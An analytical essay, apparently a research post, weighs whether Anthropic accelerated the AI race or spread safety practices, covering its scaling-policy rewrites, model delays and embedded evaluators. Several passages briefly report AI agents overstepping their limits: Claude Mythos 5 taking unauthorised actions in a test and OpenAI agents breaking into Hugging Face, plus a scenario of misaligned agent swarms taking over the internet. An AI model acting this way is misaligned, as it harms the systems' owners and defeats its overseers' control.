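Hubinger hadn't heard of a commitment that Moskovitz thought he had heard, so their accounts conflict less than they might seem to. Amodei may have described the same intention more firmly to an investor than other staff did to a recruit. The idea was more than a rumour, since Moskovitz and Gwern both got it from talking to Amodei, and in March 2022 he had said publicly that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead. But he didn't call that a promise, and nobody has produced a written one.

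Keeping to the limit would have become very expensive. Amodei told TIME that Claude 3 cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and he expected the frontier models of 2024 to cost about $1 billion each. On that trend, the next generation would cost around $10 billion. A company that always sold the second-best model would have had trouble raising so much. One commenter found it implausible that a business with hundreds of staff and billions in investment would ever keep such a commitment. Another replied that it had seemed more believable before ChatGPT, when much less money was at stake.

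Amodei has since given a reason for wanting to lead. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a long post from October 2026 in which Amodei says he has learned repeatedly that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier. That could be a good reason to change strategy, but early supporters might reasonably have wanted to hear about the change before Claude 3 came out. Anthropic never made this promise publicly, and if Amodei made it privately, the company dropped it without announcing it.

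### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic also gave some power over the company to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in it. When Perrigo wrote in 2024, the members could elect and dismiss one of the five directors, and the number they controlled was due to rise to three by that November. A majority of directors could in principle refuse to release a profitable model.

Critics dispute how much of this power is real. One points out that Anthropic has not published its agreement with investors, which might prevent the trust's directors from firing the chief executive. The same critic found no sign that Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix whom the trust appointed to the board, was especially concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. This is fairly weak evidence, because directors can care about a subject without discussing it in public, and the critic is guessing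 at the terms of an agreement they haven't seen. But Anthropic could settle the question about the agreement by publishing it.

Outsiders would also learn little about a conflict inside the company if the people involved couldn't discuss it. Until 2024 Anthropic asked some departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and not to reveal that they had made the promise. The company stopped enforcing these agreements after Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, wrote about them. It said some of the agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had signed one, replied that his had very explicitly forbidden him to mention it.

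Perrigo describes no case in which the trust's members and Anthropic's managers disagreed about a costly decision. Unless they have done so privately, Anthropic has kept to this arrangement without having to give anything up.

### How Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy

Anthropic made its most detailed public promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sorted the safeguards for more capable models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 deals mainly with models that could help people with fairly modest resources make chemical or biological weapons, and it required Anthropic to protect those models better against misuse and theft. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about what models at those levels could do.

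| Version | In force from | What changed | How Anthropic presented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Anthropic promised to plan for a pause in training, and to define the tests for the next level before training models at the current one | As a public commitment |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Both of these promises disappeared | It did not mention either removal |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | It listed this as a new change, though it had removed the promise in version 2.0 |
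| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that process a model's weights | It made the change about a week before releasing the first model to need ASL-3 |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Anthropic no longer promised to keep risks acceptable whatever its rivals did | It published a long explanation |

Anthropic's promise to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training" was the one most likely to cost it money. A company that takes this seriously keeps money in reserve and avoids contracts that depend on releasing the next model on time. Anthropic removed the promise without telling anyone, before any pause had tested it, and this made it harder for investors and staff to ask whether it still had such a reserve.

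Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security requirement just before the safeguards were needed. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who has worked with Anthropic, thought the change might significantly reduce the security the policy required. Protecting a model completely from the engineers who work on it may be unrealistic, and if so, the original requirement was a mistake. But if a company can relax a requirement when a model is about to fall under it, the requirement does little to restrain what the company does with that model.

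Anthropic did introduce the other ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, including programs that screen users' requests and Claude's replies for help with such weapons. It kept this part of the policy, but doing so was not very expensive, and it later described the cost as reasonable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

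Nine months later the company gave up that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic hopes to advance the industry-wide measures by example and by lobbying, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

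Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. The company had hoped to show the world when a model became dangerous, but its tests were inconclusive. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that better models are out before they finish. Governments had been slow to act. According to the research organisation RAND, one level of security that the old policy might eventually have required was "currently not possible" for anyone. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought that this would defeat their purpose.

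These are serious reasons, and the main one comes from the race literature. But the founders had known for years that a company acting alone might lose ground to less careful competitors, a problem two of Anthropic's early staff had helped write about in 2019. They had reason to expect this problem when the company made its promise in 2023.

The old policy also had an exception for when a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. In that case, according to the version 2 clause Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards as long as it admitted the overall risk and made a serious effort to persuade the US government to act. So Anthropic already had a way to avoid falling behind a reckless rival. Mowshowitz points out that the new version lets it cross a threshold first. That change matters mainly to a company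 that expects to be in the lead.

The LessWrong user joanv noticed that the new policy took effect on 24 February, the same day that Anthropic gave staff access to an early version of Mythos, a very strong model. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show that one caused the other. Companies usually take some time to write a policy of this length, Mythos had passed an alignment review, and nobody has shown that the old policy would have stopped staff from using it.

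The new policy adds a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and that outside experts review the reports in some circumstances. Anthropic must also publish safety goals and grade its own progress, though it says the goals are not hard commitments. It promises to follow some of its recommendations for the industry if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. These measures give outsiders more to criticise, but they don't require Anthropic to stop.

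Critics mostly agreed that the old promise had been unrealistic, but not on how much blame Anthropic deserved for making it. Mowshowitz thought that people had relied on it and that Anthropic had broken its word, though he gave the company credit for saying so in advance. Habryka thought that Anthropic should never have published the policy and was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. Holden Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original promises, but he later pushed for the change from inside the company. He noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if others didn't make similar commitments.

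In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, thinks it better for a company to be honest than to keep a promise on paper that it won't follow. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic therefore changed the central promise of the RSP openly, before that promise had forced it to stop anything. We can't tell from this what the company would have done if a model had reached a threshold while the old rule still applied. But people who supported Anthropic because they expected it to bind itself had much less reason to support it after February 2026. Anthropic also kept revising the new version, and had reached version 3.4 by 8 July.

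### Holding back Mythos

Within weeks of dropping its promise to stop, Anthropic made one of its biggest sacrifices for safety. It announced Mythos in April 2026 but did not release a model of that class to the public until June. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), it waited partly because Mythos was extremely good at getting past cybersecurity defences. Amodei later wrote that waiting had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

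Anthropic gave up more after weakening its written commitments than it had visibly given up under the RSP before, which complicates judging the company only by those commitments. A defender could say that Anthropic's caution comes from its managers and staff and doesn't need a rule. But this kind of caution is hard to rely on, since nobody can know in advance when the managers will think a delay is worth the money.

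The delay also limited sales more than research. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos since February, so the company could use the model for its own work while customers waited. Anthropic kept to its decision not to release Mythos until June, but according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

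### Refusing military uses

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was already developing when the company rewrote the RSP. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it can use to keep a supplier out of defence work. Anthropic sued over the designation, which it called retaliation. During the dispute, OpenAI signed its own contract with the department.

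Anthropic faced more direct pressure over this limit than over any other, and kept it. The government told the company what it wanted, punished it for refusing, and could have ended the dispute if Anthropic had given in. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes lose business over a principle. It is weaker evidence about race dynamics, because a company can turn down a military customer and still build its next model as fast as before.

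In his October 2026 post, Amodei counted both this dispute and the Mythos delay among Anthropic's costly choices. He also listed its support for a California safety law and for export controls, its refusal to sell to companies based in China, and its strict filters against biological misuse. He was replying to Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies. Calvin's own list included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the end of the RSP's unilateral commitments, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei called the spending ordinary business, defended the RSP changes as necessary for flexibility, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better.

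Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic made substantial sacrifices for the items on Amodei's list, but thinks that other considerations left it little choice in several cases. The two lists are hard to combine into one verdict because they cover different things. Refusing a customer shows that Anthropic will give up revenue. Most of what Calvin objects to either helps Anthropic build powerful AI sooner or makes it harder for anyone to stop it, which is what the warnings about races were about.

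### Did slowing down make little sense in 2023?

By the summer of 2026 Anthropic was also limiting its training. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI paused some of its own training for two weeks after its agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because both companies paused, each lost less ground to the other than it would have by pausing alone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify.

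Anthropic had already started to argue for a slower industry. In June, Quartz (2026) reported that the company had called for a system that would let governments and leading developers slow or pause together. In September, Amodei wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

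He also defended his earlier position, arguing that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive much, so in his view studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he wrote, the models had become an almost endless source of insight into how AI goes wrong, and an extra year or two before they reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

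A month of safety research is plausibly worth more now than in 2023, and someone who expects only one long delay should probably save it for when the research is most useful. But Amodei's comparison goes too far. In 2023 Anthropic was planning to train deception into small models to study how deception works, which suggests that its researchers could have learned something from weak models. Anthropic also promised that year to plan for a pause, though only one that its own tests showed to be necessary.

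A delay in 2023 might also have given governments a better start on the work Amodei now wants them to do, although they could have wasted the time. He wants them to set common safety standards, limit the pace of development and eventually negotiate with authoritarian states. This work takes years, and in February 2026 Anthropic was complaining about how slowly governments had moved. In 2026 Amodei also said he had withheld Claude in 2022 partly because an arms race might not leave enough time.

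He could answer that keeping one chatbot in-house is very different from asking every leading lab to stop training for six months, and that he supported only the first. That would be consistent, but it's a weaker claim than saying that nobody in 2023 could have made good use of a slowdown.

In the September essay, Anthropic made one promise that did not depend on its rivals. It would give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. So far it has partly kept this promise. Researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worked inside the company from August to October, but according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz thinks the access has fallen short of the promise, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect.

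### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January so that it could improve its security and alignment work first. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. WPXI reported that no particular incident led to the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, according to the Japanese news site Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

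The delay does little to postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median estimate of two to three days from the AI Futures Project's model of AI development, but thinks this is slightly too low. Even if the true figure is slightly higher, each week that Anthropic waits delays these capabilities by less than half a day. One reason is that its research continues during the delay, so it can start in January with better methods than it had in November.

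Anthropic's models are also improving faster, with METR estimating that their ability to do well-specified tasks was growing about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. If the company kept up twice last year's pace for 46 weeks and made no progress for the other six, it would still make about 1.8 times as much progress as in a full year at the old pace.

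A delay can cost the company a lot even if it helps the world little, because its rivals are so close behind. But investors didn't seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement.

That rise is poor evidence of how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Tech Trenches points out that an index provider was adding Anthropic to some widely used stock indexes at the end of that day, which forced the funds that track them to buy shares. Investors could also have known about the delay for a month, because Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October disclosed that it was postponing the training of a new model "for more than a month". And the essay contained good news for shareholders. Amodei wrote that Claude was helping the company replace outside software with its own, and the shares of software companies such as Salesforce and Adobe fell during the day. We can infer at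 most that investors did not expect the delay to do serious damage.

Outsiders can't easily check it either. Anthropic had not published the original date, it will decide for itself when its safeguards are good enough, and it kept releasing products, including new versions of Claude on 9 November. Tech Trenches cites the legal risks of false statements in a prospectus as a reason to believe that the company did postpone something. As of early December, Anthropic appears to be keeping to this limit, but it only has to do so until it is satisfied with its own safeguards.

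The delay also complicates the company's argument from February. Anthropic refused then to commit to pausing alone, arguing that a careful company that stopped might lose its influence. By November it thought it could wait at least six weeks without agreement from its rivals. The two positions are consistent if a short delay leaves Anthropic near the front and a long one doesn't. But in that case it could have kept an unconditional promise to make short delays, instead of dropping any commitment to pause alone.

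The other new limit got less attention but could matter more. After Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for 14 days for research on making future models more capable, though it can still use it for safety and security work. If each model helps build the next, this wait slows every step. Lifland estimates that keeping the wait throughout a period of very rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects that to delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

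Anthropic calls the 14-day wait an experiment, so it has not promised to continue it. It also decides for itself which research counts as safety work, which can be hard to judge because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful. An evaluator with full access to the company's records could check how staff used a new model during those two weeks, but the essay does not say that anyone will.

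## Did Anthropic speed up the race, raise rivals' safety standards, or both?

Anthropic probably did both. The clearest evidence that it sped up the race is that rumours about its chatbot reportedly made OpenAI rush out ChatGPT. On the day Anthropic announced one of its safety measures, OpenAI's chief executive promised to match it, which is the clearest evidence that Anthropic raised rivals' standards. Most other claims about its influence rely on the order of events, or on guesses about what the industry would look like without it.

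### The release of ChatGPT

In 2022 some OpenAI staff were building a "super-assistant", while co-founder John Schulman worked on a separate chat interface. Managers considered launching a chat product alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. According to a June 2026 Reuters report carried by Inside Retail, rumours of Anthropic's project reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022, and Sam Altman told staff to get a chatbot ready as fast as possible. ChatGPT came out on 30 November, about three and a half months before GPT-4.

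Reuters relied on four unnamed people speaking years later, and a date that managers had considered is not a firm plan. But part of the story was reported earlier. *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* (Roose, 2023) reported that in mid-November an OpenAI executive gave staff two weeks to release a chatbot, which confused some of them because they had spent the year working towards GPT-4. This is early evidence for the sudden deadline, but the link to Anthropic comes from the Reuters sources. Forbes reported in February 2023, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that OpenAI nearly didn't release ChatGPT and that its employees were unimpressed by it. That makes it more plausible that something outside the company prompted the release.

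Without Anthropic, OpenAI would probably have had less reason to hurry in November 2022. Another competitor might have had the same effect, but the most likely ones were being cautious. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that large technology companies had been nervous about chatbots since 2016, when Microsoft withdrew one called Tay within a day because users had got it to make racist remarks. Meta took down a science model, Galactica, after three days in November 2022.

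Anthropic was holding Claude back at the time, partly to avoid starting a race. This didn't prevent the race because hearing that Claude existed was enough to spur OpenAI. Similarly, in the 2013 race model, a team may cut its precautions when it learns that a rival is close behind, even if the rival has released nothing.

The rush gave OpenAI's safety staff little time to prepare. A report quoted by Willison (2023) describes the launch as so low-key that many employees, including some in safety roles, didn't notice it. But ChatGPT used an older model, and GPT-4 still came out in March. The rumours therefore seem to have affected the timing of the chatbot's public release more than the timing of OpenAI's work on its best model.

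The boom that followed had the larger effect. According to an article on the AI Now Institute's website, ChatGPT probably pushed other companies to release products, and Google launched its chatbot, Bard, in March 2023. If the whole boom started three months early, the powerful models of 2026 may also have arrived up to three months early, and Amodei thinks extra time is very valuable now. Losing a few months in 2022 may therefore have done harm, even if a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, as he later came to think. Governments also started paying attention sooner, which offsets some of the loss.

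### Investment and talent

If Jaan Tallinn is right that venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic without him, his investment did little to speed up AI. But his argument only addresses who funded Anthropic, and the company may still have brought new money into the industry.

Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that OpenAI's revenue has grown three to four times a year and Anthropic's about ten times. The combined revenue of the frontier companies in Todd's figures, which leave out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in the first part of 2026. The total speeds up as Anthropic's share gets larger. If Anthropic had a fifth of the revenue and grew tenfold while OpenAI grew 3.5 times, the total would grow 4.8 times. If it had half, the total would grow 6.75 times. (The shares are only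 for illustration.)

Anthropic's largest effect on the pace of AI could come through its revenue, which pays for more computing power. But some of its customers would otherwise have bought from OpenAI or Google. If half of Anthropic's revenue would have gone to rivals, only the other half is new money for the industry, and nobody has measured the real fraction.

Competition for investors also put pressure on OpenAI's managers. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing on 1 June 2026, and OpenAI followed a week later. Reuters reported that Altman clashed with his chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, over whether OpenAI could be ready in time, and told her to work it out or find bankers and lawyers who could. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that by September he had postponed the listing until 2027 because of safety concerns. OpenAI could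 therefore resist this pressure when it had a strong enough reason.

The effect of moving talent is harder to judge because it depends on where Anthropic's thousands of recruits would otherwise have worked. A researcher who left Google in 2022, when Google was reluctant to release chatbots, probably sped up AI more by joining Anthropic than one who came from OpenAI. The founders' departure may have slowed OpenAI for a while, since it lost people who had built GPT-3.

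When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, the directors spoke to Amodei about merging OpenAI and Anthropic under his leadership. Armstrong and colleagues had recommended mergers as a way to make a race safer. A former OpenAI executive testified that the board considered the merger "extremely briefly", and Altman was back within days.

### Products that rivals had to answer

OpenAI and Anthropic have each changed plans in response to the other. In late 2025 Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code, its tool for programmers, and OpenAI responded by moving more resources into its own coding product, Codex. A year earlier, Amodei had moved researchers to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, after he saw OpenAI's early success with them. In one week of September 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new way to connect to outside tools and Anthropic gave Claude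 a place to run code. *AI Roundup 135* noted that both features came with warnings about malicious instructions and lost data, and that competitors now copied any major feature within months or even weeks.

The evidence here is better than the evidence on talent because the changes were visible and the causes of some were reported. Coding tools are probably the most important case, because AI companies use them to build their next models. But OpenAI also competed with Google and had its own reasons to sell coding tools, so Anthropic more likely affected how soon OpenAI invested heavily in them than whether it did.

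People who worry about AI argued most about the release of Claude 3 in March 2024. Critics said it would make the race worse, and one defender tried to work out how. If OpenAI responded by releasing its next model three months early, it would have to save that time on training, teaching the model to behave, safety tests or product tests. Since the new model would have to beat Claude 3, OpenAI probably wouldn't cut the training, so it would be more likely to cut the tests. The defender thought this would do little harm with the next model, but might set a bad precedent for later ones that were actually dangerous. OpenAI might also put more of its future staff and computing power into capabilities instead of safety.

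The defender still thought Claude 3 was unlikely to bring OpenAI's next release forward. GPT-4 had been out for a year, and Google had already published results for its strongest Gemini model. The defender thought that, at worst, ideas OpenAI picked up from Claude 3 might speed up AI by three months. The defender also believed having Anthropic near the frontier had led OpenAI to invest more in safety, and concluded that the release was probably not harmful overall. A possible objection was that the safety work Anthropic encouraged might not work and would give everyone false confidence.

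OpenAI hurried ChatGPT's release after hearing only rumours, which weakens this defence a little. But adding a chat window to an existing model is easier than finishing a new model early. There is no good evidence that Claude 3 changed an OpenAI release date, so the claim that it did harm is an inference from how races usually work.

### Anthropic's own speed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, based partly on an index that combines scores on many tests. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.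 Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI helping with the research.

The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Either way, the estimate compares Anthropic with its own past, not with a world without Anthropic, where OpenAI might have automated its research just as quickly.

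According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic argues that if one developer halted, this would change who leads but achieve nothing broader. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that being ahead accelerates the field, unless the acceleration is small. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions to METR's report, saying that publishing the evidence risked giving others "a roadmap" for going faster. Anthropic therefore believes it has methods that would speed up its rivals, and staff who change jobs could take those methods with them.

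### How hiring could spread safety practices

Amodei's best-developed explanation of the race to the top is about recruitment. When new recruits tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, those companies learn that they are losing good people because they lack those practices. Amodei says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He compares this process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to coordinate it.

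Competition for researchers should do more to make rivals adopt cheap safety practices than expensive ones. To use invented figures, suppose a rival loses ten researchers a year, each worth $5 million to it, because it lacks a practice. It would gain by spending up to $50 million a year on the practice, enough for a team of outside evaluators, but it wouldn't accept a delay that costs $1 billion. This pressure also depends on candidates giving their real reasons. Mowshowitz worries that people who want to fit in at Anthropic will praise its practices whether or not they care about them, and so mislead other companies about what recruits want.

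Amodei does not name the companies or the practices, and a company can become "much more interested" in a practice without adopting it. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence that it works is his own account.

### Three safety frameworks in eight months

Defenders of Anthropic most often point to the Responsible Scaling Policy, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar documents soon afterwards.

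| | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| First published | 19 September 2023 | 18 December 2023, as a beta | 17 May 2024 |
| How it measures danger | Safety levels that rise with a model's dangerous abilities | Four risk levels in four areas, including cyberattacks and a model acting on its own | "Critical capability levels" in areas such as biology and cyberattacks |
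| Original consequence | Anthropic pauses if its safeguards aren't ready for the next level | OpenAI doesn't release a model if the remaining risk is above "medium", or develop it further if it is above "high" | DeepMind plans safeguards for models that reach a level, and aims to have the system working by early 2025 |

All three companies test for dangerous abilities, set thresholds in advance and tie safeguards to them. Anthropic published its policy first, and the others followed within eight months. This fits with the others copying Anthropic, but also with all three responding to the same pressure.

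The leading AI companies were under a lot of the same pressure to publish safety policies. Before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the British government asked them to do so, and to include how they would scale up their models responsibly. OpenAI announced in late October, days before the summit, that it was working on such a policy. DeepMind published its framework four days before a second summit opened in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to produce frameworks of this kind.

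Much of the idea also came from outside Anthropic. ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, helped develop it. ARC Evals was then part of Paul Christiano's non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and trained no frontier models. Anthropic was the first company to adopt the idea.

Anthropic also encouraged governments to ask for such policies, so copying and government pressure overlap as explanations. Without Anthropic, the non-profit ARC Evals might have persuaded OpenAI or DeepMind to go first, but probably later, because it would have had no rival's example to point to. This suggests that Anthropic brought these frameworks forward by some months. There is much less reason to think they would never have existed without it.

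By 2026 large developers also had a legal reason to have a safety framework, because California's safety law, SB 53, requires them to publish one. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate document to meet this requirement, alongside its own policy.

The exceptions spread as well. By October 2024, Anthropic's policy had an exception that applied if rivals were less careful. In February 2025, DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which would protect society only if other companies adopted similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. In February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which was close to what DeepMind had done a year earlier.

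The companies may have added these exceptions independently, because they all worry about being the only careful one. But a defender who credits Anthropic with its rivals' frameworks because it published first should also hold it partly responsible for some of the exceptions.

Firmer evidence of cooperation comes from August 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, OpenAI called this the first exercise of its kind. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's reasoning models were at least as well aligned as its own, and that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models showed some concerning behaviour, especially around misuse. Askell and colleagues had recommended in 2019 that developers work together on tests. OpenAI could have done the 2025 exercise with DeepMind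 instead of Anthropic.

### A promise matched on the same day

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators employee-like access and have them help assess models during training. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman replied the same day that this was "a great idea, and we will do the same", in a post reproduced in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO's call to pace AI development* (2026).

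This is the best evidence for a race to the top, because the person who made the decision said what he was responding to. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic made OpenAI more cautious in general. A day earlier, Ghaffary and Metz had reported in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff* that Altman was telling employees OpenAI might slow down, perhaps together with other labs. In July, more than 1,000 people at the major AI companies had signed a petition calling for a way to slow development. OpenAI was also dealing with the Hugging Face attack. That week, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had quit Anthropic and accused both of "gambling with our lives" in posts that drew more than 150 million views.

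These events put pressure on Anthropic too, so they may explain why both companies wanted to act. They are a weaker explanation for why OpenAI chose this particular measure within hours of Amodei's essay.

The government soon asked for something similar. On 29 September, the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. According to CityNews' *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026), they agreed to work with an "independent external auditor" and set up board committees to review the auditors' reports. An auditor who checks a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator with an employee's access.

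OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives the terms:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months, to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.
- METR is examining one large training run for misbehaviour, though it had proposed a broader survey. The two organisations have yet to agree on the scope of another study, of OpenAI's monitoring.
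- Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both sides intend a longer study in early 2027.
- Goodfire is studying the inside of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information. It can't demand them from Apollo just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can say how redactions affect its conclusions. The studies are useful and the groups are well qualified, but none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the main purpose of the evaluators Amodei proposed.

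The evaluators also have far less access than an employee would. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that nobody had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to staff. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee approaches Apollo without prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had fired in October, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that such work has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

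OpenAI presented the programme as a way to meet the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Anthropic's example may therefore have shaped the pledge, but the weaker accord may have had more influence on what OpenAI did.

Anthropic hasn't set a much clearer standard. Amodei says it has begun working with embedded evaluators, but Mowshowitz thinks neither company has provided the full access it promised. METR's study of Anthropic's speed doesn't settle whether Anthropic has, because McCandlish says the study began well before the pledge and is separate from it. If Anthropic gives its evaluators only part of the access it promised, its rivals can match it by doing the same.

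In September, five months after Anthropic delayed Mythos, OpenAI also held back a model because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. This could be another case of following Anthropic, but the Hugging Face attack gave OpenAI a strong reason of its own. The day after it held back the model, OpenAI introduced agents meant to work for users around the clock.

### What the founders could have foreseen

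The founders' decision should be judged only by the effects they could have expected in 2021. They could have expected to put pressure on OpenAI. The 2013 model and the earlier criticism of OpenAI both described how a new competitor makes a leader hurry, and the founders knew Altman well enough to guess how he might react. They could also have expected Altman to hear about their work, because the two companies' researchers knew each other. They couldn't have predicted ChatGPT's success, but they could still have seen that a model kept in-house might speed up a rival.

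Anthropic's founders could have broadly foreseen the effect on investment, since a successful company would obviously spend its income on more computing power. But nobody could reasonably have predicted that revenue would grow tenfold a year.

The founders' influence on safety was harder to predict. They knew that labs would share useful research and that safety-minded researchers were scarce enough to have some bargaining power, so they could have expected rivals to copy practices that were easy to adopt or helped with hiring. Askell and colleagues had also explained why companies avoid precautions that leave them vulnerable to less careful competitors, so the founders had reason to expect that more burdensome limits would spread less easily.

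Much of the outside pressure that helped these practices spread came after Anthropic's founding. In early 2021 there had been no international AI safety summits, and no swarm of agents had attacked another company. Public interest in AI grew quickly after ChatGPT, which OpenAI reportedly rushed out because of Anthropic. Anthropic may have helped create the pressure for safety partly by speeding up the race, but nothing in the founders' early accounts suggests that they planned this. In 2021 they had more reason to expect that they would add to the race than that their rivals would adopt costly safeguards.
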